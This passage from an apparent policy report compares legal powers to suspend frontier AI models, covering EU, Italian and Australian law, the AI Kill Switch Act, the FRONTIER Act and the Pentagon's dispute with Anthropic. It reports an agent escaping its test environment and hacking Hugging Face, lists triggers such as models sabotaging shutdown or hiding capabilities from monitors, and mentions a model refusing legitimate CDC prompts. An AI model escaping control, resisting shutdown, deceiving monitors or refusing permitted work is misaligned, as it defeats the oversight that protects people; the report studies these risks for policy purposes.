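That authority, the Garante, has a four-member board elected by parliament. On March 30, 2023, its president, acting alone, signed an urgent order against OpenAI, subject to ratification by the board. The order barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante's reasons included a recent leak of users' data and the lack of both a legal basis for training on personal data and an age check. OpenAI couldn't offer ChatGPT in Italy without processing this data, so it withdrew the service there.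 On April 11 the board listed the changes it wanted, and ChatGPT returned on April 28.

The Garante acted even faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. On January 28, 2025, it asked the companies behind the service what data they collected. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante found this reply wholly insufficient and, on January 30, ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data.

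An independent regulator can therefore act about as quickly as a minister. But both orders rested on data protection law, and the Garante had no power to judge whether either model could, for example, help someone attack a power grid. The second order also didn't affect people running downloaded copies of DeepSeek's weights. The Garante would find it harder to act against OpenAI today, because the company now serves Europeans through an Irish subsidiary and Ireland's regulator takes the lead. Other national authorities can still act urgently, but only on their own territory and for at most three months.

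Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores such a request up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began to apply on August 2, 2026, a year after the providers' duties did. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with those duties.

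Article 93 sets an oddly loose condition for its strongest measure, the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model. The measure need only be "necessary and appropriate", a condition that applies to everything the Commission can request under the article. To demand steps that reduce a risk, the Commission also needs an evaluation that has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The procedure is more cautious, so the power suits a problem that develops over weeks. The Commission may begin with a structured dialogue and can make a provider's promises binding. The Act also borrows hearing rights from EU product law, which normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond, with an exception for urgent dangers to health or safety.

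The AI Office, a specialist unit inside the Commission, does the technical work, and a scientific panel of independent experts can send it alerts. The Commission is probably the best informed of the issuers discussed here, but it is less insulated from politics than a court or the Garante, because the commissioners also negotiate trade with the United States, where most of the largest developers are based.

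Australia wrote its powers for critical infrastructure, such as power grids, hospitals and data storage. After a serious incident, Part 3A of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act lets the home affairs minister authorise officials to demand information, direct a company to act, or ask the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber agency, to do the work itself. The minister can authorise a request to the Directorate only if the prime minister and the defence minister agree, which they may do orally. An authorisation lasts at most 20 days.

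The Act also requires that the incident threaten serious harm to Australia's stability, defence or security, and that no other regulatory system can provide a practical and effective response. Before directing a company to act, the minister must also be satisfied that the company is unwilling or unable to deal with the incident itself, and that the direction is proportionate and technically feasible. Under a similar test in June, Lutnick would have had to explain why asking Anthropic for a repair was not enough.

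Part 3A probably would not cover a model developer as such, since the Act protects listed kinds of infrastructure. A minister could more plausibly direct the data centre that hosts a model, or a hospital that relies on one. An AI law could usefully adopt the Act's graduated approval, under which one minister can approve ordinary measures but the most intrusive measure needs three.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

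Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the US House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. The bill would give the emergency power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA. The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence but would not need their agreement.

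That list oddly omits the Defense Secretary. Just Security describes a presidential memorandum from early June that aims to ensure no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A shutdown ordered by Homeland Security would formally have the government's approval, but the bill doesn't require anyone to warn the Pentagon.

**Which developers.** The bill covers companies that operate an AI system whose training computation would cost more than $100 million at market prices, offer it to others through an API, hosted service or similar mechanism, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. Companies that only publish weights for download therefore seem to fall outside the bill, as do newcomers that have trained a powerful model but not yet sold much. The Secretary could change these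 definitions, and would have to revisit them by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year afterward. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that CISA would also decide which security incidents count, but the bill doesn't let the agency change that definition.

**What trigger.** The Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

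- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the model down;
- unintended conduct by the model that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the model of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

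Only the second kind requires any harm. A coding agent hiding a failed test from the software monitoring it would seem to count as the third kind. The main protection against a shutdown would then be the requirement that the Secretary's response be proportionate.

In another way the trigger is very narrow, because the Secretary could not order anything until an incident had happened, even with excellent evidence of a coming disaster. The bill mentions credible risk only in its guidance on what shutdown capability to require, although Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised it for letting the government act when a system poses a credible risk of catastrophe.

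The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to the problems caused by two events. One was the Commerce order. The other came in July, when an agent combining OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But all four kinds of incident exclude "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agent escaped during an internal evaluation of its hacking ability, and Amazon's researchers were testing Fable 5's safeguards.

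For the OpenAI case, Homeland Security could reply that the test ended once the agent was loose on another company's systems. That reading seems reasonable because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, though the bill does not define "other structured testing". The Anthropic case is harder because nobody reported that Fable 5 resisted shutdown, hid anything or caused damage. An official might argue that a jailbroken model pursues a goal its developer did not intend, but the known example came from researchers. The bill probably would not have authorised the June order.

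The Secretary's order may include any of the shutdown steps that developers must maintain the ability to carry out, and the word "include" leaves room for others. A developer that receives an order would have to tell users, as far as practicable, how the order affects them, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. The Secretary would then have to verify compliance by audit, inspection or other forensic means.

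Within 90 days of the US House of Representatives bill's enactment, CISA would have to issue rules requiring developers to be able to carry out shutdown steps, from suspending a single account to stopping the whole system. The Secretary could identify the account, and a risk that its holder will break the developer's own terms of service would be enough for the requirement to cover it. The bill only tells the Secretary to consider requiring the intermediate steps, although its sponsors say it establishes a graduated response, from slowing a model to shutting it down. Developers would have 15 days after learning of an incident to report it, which is slow for an emergency system because a model could misbehave for two weeks before the official who can stop it hears from the company.

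The developer would have 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider the order. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The developer could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days. The order would have no expiry date. The bill does not require the Secretary to give the developer written reasons or conditions for lifting the order, and it sets no deadline for the required report to Congress.

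The maximum penalty for disobeying an order is $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. For a company with the minimum revenue of $500 million a year, that is more than fourteen times its daily revenue. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so it could afford to defy the order for a while, although the Attorney General could also ask a court to make it comply.

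The bill has not become law. Lieu has since won election as chair of the House Democratic caucus. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on November 26 that he wants the shutdown powers passed in the lame-duck session, the weeks before the newly elected Congress takes over in January. Bills not passed by then lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### The FRONTIER Act

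Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a much longer bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on the same day. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would give the power to the Secretary of Commerce. It covers any developer that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whatever its revenue. An order could restrict development and internal use as well as public access, so it could apply to a model like OpenAI's unreleased one.

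The trigger is an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Unlike Lieu and Moran's bill, this trigger allows action before anything has gone wrong.

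"Imminent" is a weaker limit than it appears, because the bill defines it as "present or impending" and applies it to the risk rather than the harm. A model with weak safeguards arguably presents a risk today even if nobody is likely to exploit it for a year.

The bill also only partly settles June's argument over how to measure danger. Under the bill, information does not count toward a model's danger if the public can get it in similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. Anthropic's evidence that rival models found the same vulnerabilities would not qualify for that exclusion. But another clause counts help with a weapon only if it is "not publicly available", and the company could still argue that help from a rival's chatbot is available to anyone.

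An order would come in two stages:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer must first get notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the danger is too imminent for that. The order expires after 45 days at most.
2. While the provisional order is in force, the Secretary can replace it with a final order supported by a written finding of fact. This lasts 90 days and needs a new finding for each renewal.

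Both kinds of order must describe the conduct causing the risk, set a timetable for compliance, give the criteria for lifting the restriction, and describe any repair that would remove the danger. Anthropic received none of this information on June 12. The developer can ask for a hearing within ten days, the Secretary must decide within another thirty, and the government has the burden of showing adequate evidence.

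The weak point is that the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chooses, conducts this hearing. Until a final order replaced a provisional one, courts could hear only constitutional claims against it. Under this bill, the Secretary could have imposed the June controls, which lasted 18 days, as a provisional order and never had to defend them in court on any other grounds. The Secretary could not repeat the order without materially different facts, but a few weeks of controls can ruin a product launch.

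Technical knowledge would come partly from outside government. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the largest developers would each have to retain a licensed independent verifier, which must alert the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Inside government, the Secretary would have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but could ignore the advice. A technical assessment would be required only if the Secretary had published methods for making one, so a Secretary who wanted to act quickly would have a reason not to publish any.

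The LessWrong critique points out that the bill creates this Under Secretary in one line of its definitions. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary alone, while the department's other under secretaries need a presidential nomination and a Senate vote. An earlier draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and special pay for technical staff, but the introduced bill authorises no money for the new office. If Congress left the bill unchanged, the Commerce Secretary would in practice hold the power, with a weak adviser.

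The bill's most important provision may be its exclusivity clause. No federal official, "including the President", could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through the bill's process, and a developer could sue over an attempt to do so. The clause would prevent a repeat of what happened in June only if the government admitted that catastrophic risk was its reason. Lutnick's letter cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a future Secretary could cite the same risk and argue that the clause does not apply.

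The clause also conflicts with Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act, because it overrides any other law that does not expressly refer to it, and the Act does not. If Congress passed both bills as written, Homeland Security could have power over the lesser incidents but not the most dangerous ones. The two bills would have to be reconciled first.

As of September, LegiScan listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with five sponsors from both parties.

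### The Senate draft

Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Reuters, September 11) that Senate negotiators had been discussing a different kind of power. The government could block the release of certain models it considered unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also impose a "duty of care", a legal obligation to design models to prevent catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) added that senators were debating whether the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps.

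Blocking a release is easier to justify than suspending a model in use. Nobody depends on an unreleased model yet, so a mistaken order delays the developer and reduces its revenue but doesn't cut off a hospital. There is also usually time for a hearing, which strengthens the case for using a court or regulator instead of an emergency procedure. But a power limited to blocking releases would not have helped in July, when the escaping agent used a model that OpenAI had not released.

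Most of the details remain open. In mid-September, negotiators had published no text and disagreed about who should run the safety tests (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks, wants developers to work with government experts. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wants scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models for cyber, biological and nuclear dangers. Cantwell's version would probably produce better-informed decisions, because the laboratories have expertise in weapons that neither CISA nor CAISI can easily match.

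The talks had stalled by September 29, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Ted Cruz, the committee's chair, said it would have to wait until the lame-duck session to amend and vote on a bill. Cantwell released a separate set of principles on October 7, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

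### Whether to create the power at all

Supporters of a statutory power point out that no law requires developers to be able to stop their own models. They also argue that companies can't be the only judges of when to stop. A company that suspends its best model loses customers to competitors that keep theirs running, so it has a reason to doubt bad news about it. In a letter to the Senate published by Carson's organisation, ARI (2026), a coalition argues that AI companies have not been fully transparent about incidents with unreleased models, and asks for binding safety standards set by government.

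Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported the approach of the AI Kill Switch Act. The office describes the poll as being about a guaranteed shutdown capability, which is a separate issue from who may order a shutdown. A legislature could require every large developer to maintain a working off switch without giving any official the power to order its use. Much of the praise for the Act would apply equally to that narrower law.

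Amodei's proposal, published two days before the June order, would supply some of the evidence an order needs. According to Just Security, Amodei called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party for four risks: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Somebody still has to decide what happens when a model fails, but an official who blocks a model after an independent test has written evidence from specialists, and the developer knows what to fix. That is a much better basis for an order than a warning from another company's chief executive. Developers have their own interest in how such a system works, since a large company can afford compulsory tests more easily than a small rival.

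Opponents worry most about abuse. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, called the June order "a significant escalation in the politicization of AI". Just Security argues that officials who act case by case invite the suspicion that they are favouring some companies for personal or political reasons. A permanent power would let every later administration threaten a developer it disliked, and the threat alone could change what a company builds or says in public. The AI Kill Switch Act requires an incident and a proportionate response, so *Skynet Panic or Power Grab* (Charles, 2026) overstates the power in saying that the Act lets the government shut down AI "on a whim". But the Secretary also decides whether there was an incident, and some of the definitions are broad enough to cover fairly ordinary misbehaviour.

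The power also faces practical objections. A national power reaches the developers that are easiest to find, while users can move to foreign services or downloaded models. A developer that discovers its model is hurting people already has strong reasons to stop it, including the risk of lawsuits, so the power matters only when the developer hesitates or disagrees with the government. In June the government and the company disagreed, and most of the outside specialists who spoke publicly sided with the company.

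The June order needed no new statute, and the law behind it required no public reasons, hearing or expiry date. Without new legislation, the government could still use that law. The objection that a new statute could be abused is serious, but a statute with limits should be compared with this borrowed power, which has very few, rather than with the government having no such power.

This argument supports a new power only if it replaces the old ones. A statute that adds Homeland Security's power to Commerce's gives an administration two ways to suspend a model, and officials will tend to choose whichever has fewer conditions. The FRONTIER Act has a clause meant to prevent this, and the AI Kill Switch Act does not, but the clause also needs to cover orders that have the same effect under a different stated reason. A good law would combine the FRONTIER Act's written reasons and expiry dates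 with early review by a court, and would bar officials from using other powers to suspend a model. Without that bar, opponents are probably right that the government is better off without another power.

### The laws and bills compared

| Law or bill | Issuer | Trigger | Speed | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Homeland Security Secretary, through CISA, after consulting two other officials | An incident that has already happened, outside testing | Immediate; no expiry date | Reconsideration by the Secretary, which does not pause the order; federal appeals court |
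| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Commerce Secretary, after consulting an Under Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Immediate once served; up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | Hearing inside Commerce; ordinary court review only after a final order; copies to Congress within three days |
| Senate draft (no published text) | Federal government; exact body undecided | A model the government considers unsafe | Before release; timing undecided | Challenge in federal court |
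| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission, through its AI Office | Where "necessary and appropriate" | Normally at least ten working days for a hearing | Provider's right to be heard; EU courts |
| Italian urgent orders | Garante's president or board | Unlawful processing of personal data | Two days from first question to order in the DeepSeek case | Board ratification when the president acts alone; Italian courts |
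| Australian Part 3A | Home affairs minister; agreement of the prime minister and defence minister for direct intervention | Serious incident affecting critical infrastructure, with no other effective response | Same day if necessary; authorisation lasts up to 20 days | Necessity and proportionality tests; three ministers for the strongest measure |

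## Setting limits on what an order may demand

An official can use the same legal power to give a modest order or a ruinous one, so legislators also need to limit what an order may demand. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic is the best available test of such limits, because one of the laws the Pentagon used already contained several.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the terms. The military's terms permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used the model and had no technical means to enforce the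 limits.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label intended for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. That 1950 law lets the president make companies give priority to defence contracts. Hegseth was thus threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as an essential supplier.

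Anthropic refused. In a social media post on February 27, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. About an hour later, Hegseth posted an instruction to designate Anthropic a risk and declared that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Formal letters under two statutes followed on March 4. Anthropic (2026) told an appeals court that it did not receive the written determination under one of the statutes until March 19.

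A designation excludes a supplier from government contracts, so it isn't quite an emergency order to a developer. But this one took effect immediately, without a hearing, after the company refused a demand.

### Should a supplier limit lawful military use?

The government's case starts from accountability. Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and voters can remove the politicians in charge of it, but nobody elected Anthropic. Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. The government also has a practical worry about dependence. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, described a December meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said the military would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. An officer under attack can't wait for that call. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's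 Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but objects to the uncertainty of letting the company keep control over lawful uses of something the military relies on.

Amodei replied that the Pentagon makes military decisions and that the company had never objected to a particular operation. One of the company's arguments was that it had tested Claude and did not think the model could conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law gave too little protection. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

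The government's argument is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to force a company to supply something it considers unsafe or to order other businesses to shun it. Anthropic's surveillance argument also has a weakness. If the law is out of date, Congress should update it, and one company's contract protects Americans only until the government signs with a competitor.

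### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two statutes. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that Anthropic did not meet the first statute's definition of a supply chain risk. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's instruction to contractors. The government conceded that no statute authorised that instruction.

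The second designation was not part of the case before Lin and remained in force. After the ruling, Michael announced that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the retaliation claim and accepted Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the statute's definition.

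On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case: Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

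The disagreement is partly about which danger matters. In his original memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Lin found undisputed evidence that it can't, because the military runs fixed copies that the company cannot reach. But a model can still refuse a task because of how its developer trained it. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The appeals court's worry is more plausible if it refers to refusals like these rather than to sabotage. However, the Pentagon tests each model before deploying it, and a competitor's model could also refuse at a bad moment.

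### Orders to stop and orders to do something

The worst result of a suspension order is known in advance, because the order can only turn the model off. An order to do something has no such limit, since the official can always ask for more. It also forces the developer's engineers to do the work, even if they believe it is dangerous, and if the result fails, it is unclear whether the company or the government is responsible. An official can verify a shutdown by trying to log in, but verifying that a company has properly retrained a model could take weeks.

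Drafters would do better to classify orders by whether they reduce or expand what a model does for its users, rather than by whether they are worded as orders to stop or to act. For example, ordering a developer to stop enforcing its ban on surveillance makes it provide more than before, while ordering it to build a classifier that blocks a technique requires work but leaves the product able to do less. An emergency power could cover reductions, plus a few supporting tasks such as preserving records. The government would need a contract or a court order for anything that adds a capability or removes a safeguard.

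This would occasionally cause harm. Suppose attackers have broken into a hospital network and the agency defending it needs a capability that the developer's classifiers block. The agency would have to rely on the developer's cooperation, which is probably tolerable because developers have often cooperated. Even while suing the Pentagon, Anthropic was giving other agencies access to Mythos and helping to secure critical software at no cost to its national security customers.

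Hegseth's February announcement barred military contractors from dealing with Anthropic but also told Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Trump had already threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the transition. The demand for continued service is hard to reconcile with the idea that Claude was too dangerous to use.

### The limits and what they cost

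A *stated trigger* is a fact that must exist before anyone can give the order. The first statute's trigger was a risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a military system. Michael claimed in his memo that Anthropic's contract terms met this definition because they amounted to an operational veto. Lin read the words as covering covert acts, not openly stated terms. The appeals court was applying a different statute, so its ruling doesn't strictly contradict Lin's. Still, an official clearly can interpret an abstract word like "subvert" very broadly. A trigger that describes something observable, such as a model writing working attack code, is harder to interpret that way, but it won't cover dangers that the law's drafters didn't foresee.

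The law can also require a *minimum of evidence*. Pentagon rules called for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael wrote the assessment while he was still negotiating the contract. It was four pages long and came one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Its main claim, about disabling Claude mid-operation, rested on a technical misunderstanding that Anthropic could readily have corrected, and the government later stopped relying on that claim. A reasonable minimum for an emergency is one repeatable test or documented incident, written up by someone with no stake in the outcome, and an hour or two for the developer to point out mistakes. Even this can be too slow during an attack, and the government may be unable to share evidence from a secret source.

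A *narrowest-measure rule* allows an order only if nothing milder would work. The statute Hegseth used against Anthropic contains one. The Secretary must determine in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available" and explain to Congress which measures the department considered. Hegseth included the required sentence, but six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss any alternatives. Without the duty to explain, the sentence alone might have been enough. The obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, as Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports the government's reply that it had to act quickly. The rule does cause delay, but a drafter can limit it by requiring only a sentence or two on each alternative. The larger drawback is that a narrow measure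 sometimes fails, and the harm continues until someone orders a broader one.

*Equal treatment* means that an order must cover every model with the same dangerous capability, or include a reason for leaving some out. This makes it harder for officials to punish a company they dislike in the name of safety. In the Pentagon case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, which left distrust of Anthropic as the only reason for singling it out. The rule requires a common way to measure capability. Trump's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, could supply one, because it directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a threshold for deciding which models need special attention. Testing every comparable model takes time, so the law might let an official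 act against the first model immediately and give the government a week to test the others. The rule may also lead an official to suspend all similar models, leaving customers with no substitute.

An *expiry date* puts the burden on whoever wants the order to continue. The Pentagon's designation had none. In the summer, Commerce lifted its controls on Fable 5 after 18 days. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on July 9. That was 13 days after it started a restricted preview at the government's request. Government evaluators tested the models during both periods, which suggests that two or three weeks is enough time to test a first suspicion, although two cases aren't many. The risks are that an order lapses by oversight while the danger remains, that officials renew it out of habit, or that a developer waits it out.

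Some demands should be banned from emergency orders altogether. Good candidates are handing over model weights, removing a safeguard, secretly changing how a model treats its users, and telling other businesses to stop dealing with the developer. The first two can do permanent damage, the third deceives the public, and the fourth punishes the company instead of dealing with the model. For any absolute ban, a case will eventually arise that seems to justify an exception. If a model had copied itself onto outside servers, for example, investigators might want its weights to recognise the copies. The developer could instead supply a digital fingerprint of the file, which would identify exact copies but not altered ones. The government would have to go to a judge for anything more.

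### Redrafting a broad order

Suppose a government laboratory discovers that Heron, the invented model from the earlier example, writes working attack code for one type of water-pump controller, the K-40, when a user uploads the controller's software. An official drafts this order:

> To Larkspur AI. Heron is a threat to national security. Stop offering it, and any similar model, to all users immediately. Ensure that it can never assist a cyberattack. Give this office whatever help it requests. No government supplier may use Heron. This order remains in force until further notice.

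A narrower version would change every clause.

| Broad clause | Narrow replacement | Protection lost |
|---|---|---|
| "a threat to national security" | "On March 3 our laboratory got Heron to write working attack code for K-40 controllers in seven of ten attempts. Transcripts attached." | Anyone who obtains the order learns about the weakness |
| "Stop offering it … to all users" | "Disable file uploads now. You may restore them once you can block requests to analyse or modify K-40 software." | Users can paste the software in as text until the block works, and other controllers stay exposed |
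| "any similar model" | "Two other developers whose models failed this test have received the same order." | Models that the laboratory hasn't tested remain available |
| "Ensure that it can never assist a cyberattack" | Deleted, because no developer can guarantee this | Larkspur has less reason to look for related weaknesses |
| "whatever help it requests" | "Preserve records of K-40 uploads for 30 days." | Investigators need a separate demand to learn who obtained the code |
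| "No government supplier may use Heron" | Deleted | Suppliers keep using a model that may have other faults |
| "until further notice" | "This order ends at noon on March 17 unless I renew it in writing, or earlier if the technique fails in 50 consecutive attempts by our laboratory." | The danger returns if the office misses the date or the test misses a rare success |

If the technique still worked one time in twenty, it would have about an 8% chance of failing fifty times in a row (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08). An official who finds that too risky could require 100 consecutive failures, which reduces the chance to about 0.6%.

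The most serious drawback of the narrow order is that, unlike a full suspension, it doesn't protect against weaknesses that nobody has discovered yet. How much this matters depends on the laboratory's results. If the trick worked only on the K-40, the narrow order deals with nearly all of the known danger without affecting most of Heron's users. If it worked on every controller the laboratory tried, blocking one product would be useless, and suspending Heron might well be the narrowest measure that works. The law should therefore let the official widen an order quickly when new test results justify it.

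### Requests without legal force

All of these limits apply to formal orders. An official can avoid them by telephoning a developer and asking.

The June 2 executive order is voluntary on its face. Developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful new model before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The order's section on new models includes a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or "preclearance", though some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press. But the disclaimer covers only that section, another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and the order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. The disclaimer did not prevent Commerce from imposing a licence requirement on Anthropic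 under export law ten days later.

The staged release of GPT-5.6 went further than the voluntary scheme. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that about 20 companies got access on June 26 and that the government approved who took part. Quartz (2026) quotes a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the approval was "customer by customer". OpenAI's public statement used milder wording, describing trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which suggests that OpenAI informed the government about customers rather than needing its permission.

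OpenAI linked the arrangement to the executive order, but Fortune noted that the framework the order called for did not exist yet. The company said the model had not crossed the critical cyber threshold in its own safety policy. CAISI evaluated the model while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions, and the government then cleared a wide release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The process was quick, but OpenAI had no published standard to meet and no formal decision to appeal.

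American courts limit official pressure on private companies. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that a New York financial regulator had pressed insurers and banks to drop it because of its views. The Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not coerce private parties to punish or suppress speech, and allowed the case to proceed. To identify coercion, judges consider the official's tone and power over the company, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether anyone mentioned consequences. Lin relied on *Vullo* in the Pentagon case to reject the argument that a dispute over contract terms cannot involve protected speech.

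*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided the following month, shows how hard such claims are to prove. Two states and five social media users alleged that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts. They asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order restraining the officials while the case continued. The Court held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal right to seek such an order, because they had not linked particular removals to particular pressure, and the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts. It sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether the pressure was lawful.

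Neither case would much help a customer shut out of the GPT-5.6 preview. The published accounts don't describe any explicit threat to OpenAI, and delaying a model for security tests may not count as suppressing speech. The customer would also have to show that the government caused the delay, even though OpenAI had agreed to it and called its position voluntary. OpenAI could prove more, but a company that needs the government's goodwill for its next release has little reason to sue.

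### Do strict rules push officials towards the telephone?

Limits on formal orders plausibly encourage officials to make informal requests instead. A busy official will be tempted to phone the developer if a formal order requires evidence, a written comparison of alternatives and an expiry date, while a call requires nothing.

The events of 2026 only partly fit this theory. Commerce's formal power was very easy to use in June, but officials still started with a phone call. Two weeks later they could presumably have sent OpenAI a similar letter, but the White House made a request instead. The loose formal rules may even have encouraged informal pressure, since OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a competitor, and a request is more persuasive when an official can follow it with a drastic order the same afternoon. Strict limits give officials more reason to ask informally, but they also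 make it safer for developers to refuse. Which effect is larger probably depends on the developer, since a large one with good lawyers can use the extra freedom, while a small one may not risk a dispute with the government at all.

Courts can also treat a statement as a final decision regardless of its format. The government argued that Hegseth's post to contractors could not be a final decision because he had no power to make that decision. Lin treated it as final anyway because its wording left contractors no choice. But she did so months later, and by then more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's actions, and some contractors had begun looking for ways to drop Claude.

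Requiring officials to put every request in writing would help more, because the requirement applies from the start. An official who asks a developer to withhold a model, change its output or provide data would have to confirm the request in writing within a day. The confirmation would describe what the official wants and why, cite the legal power if there is one, and otherwise state that the developer may refuse. An unconfirmed request would lapse. If the official later issued an emergency order on the same subject, the official would have to attach the earlier requests.

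Such a record would supply much of the evidence that plaintiffs lacked in *Murthy* and give judges the wording they need to apply *Vullo*. In OpenAI's case, it would have shown whether the government was approving customers or only receiving a list of them. It would also protect careful officials, who could use it to prove that they had asked politely and explained the danger.

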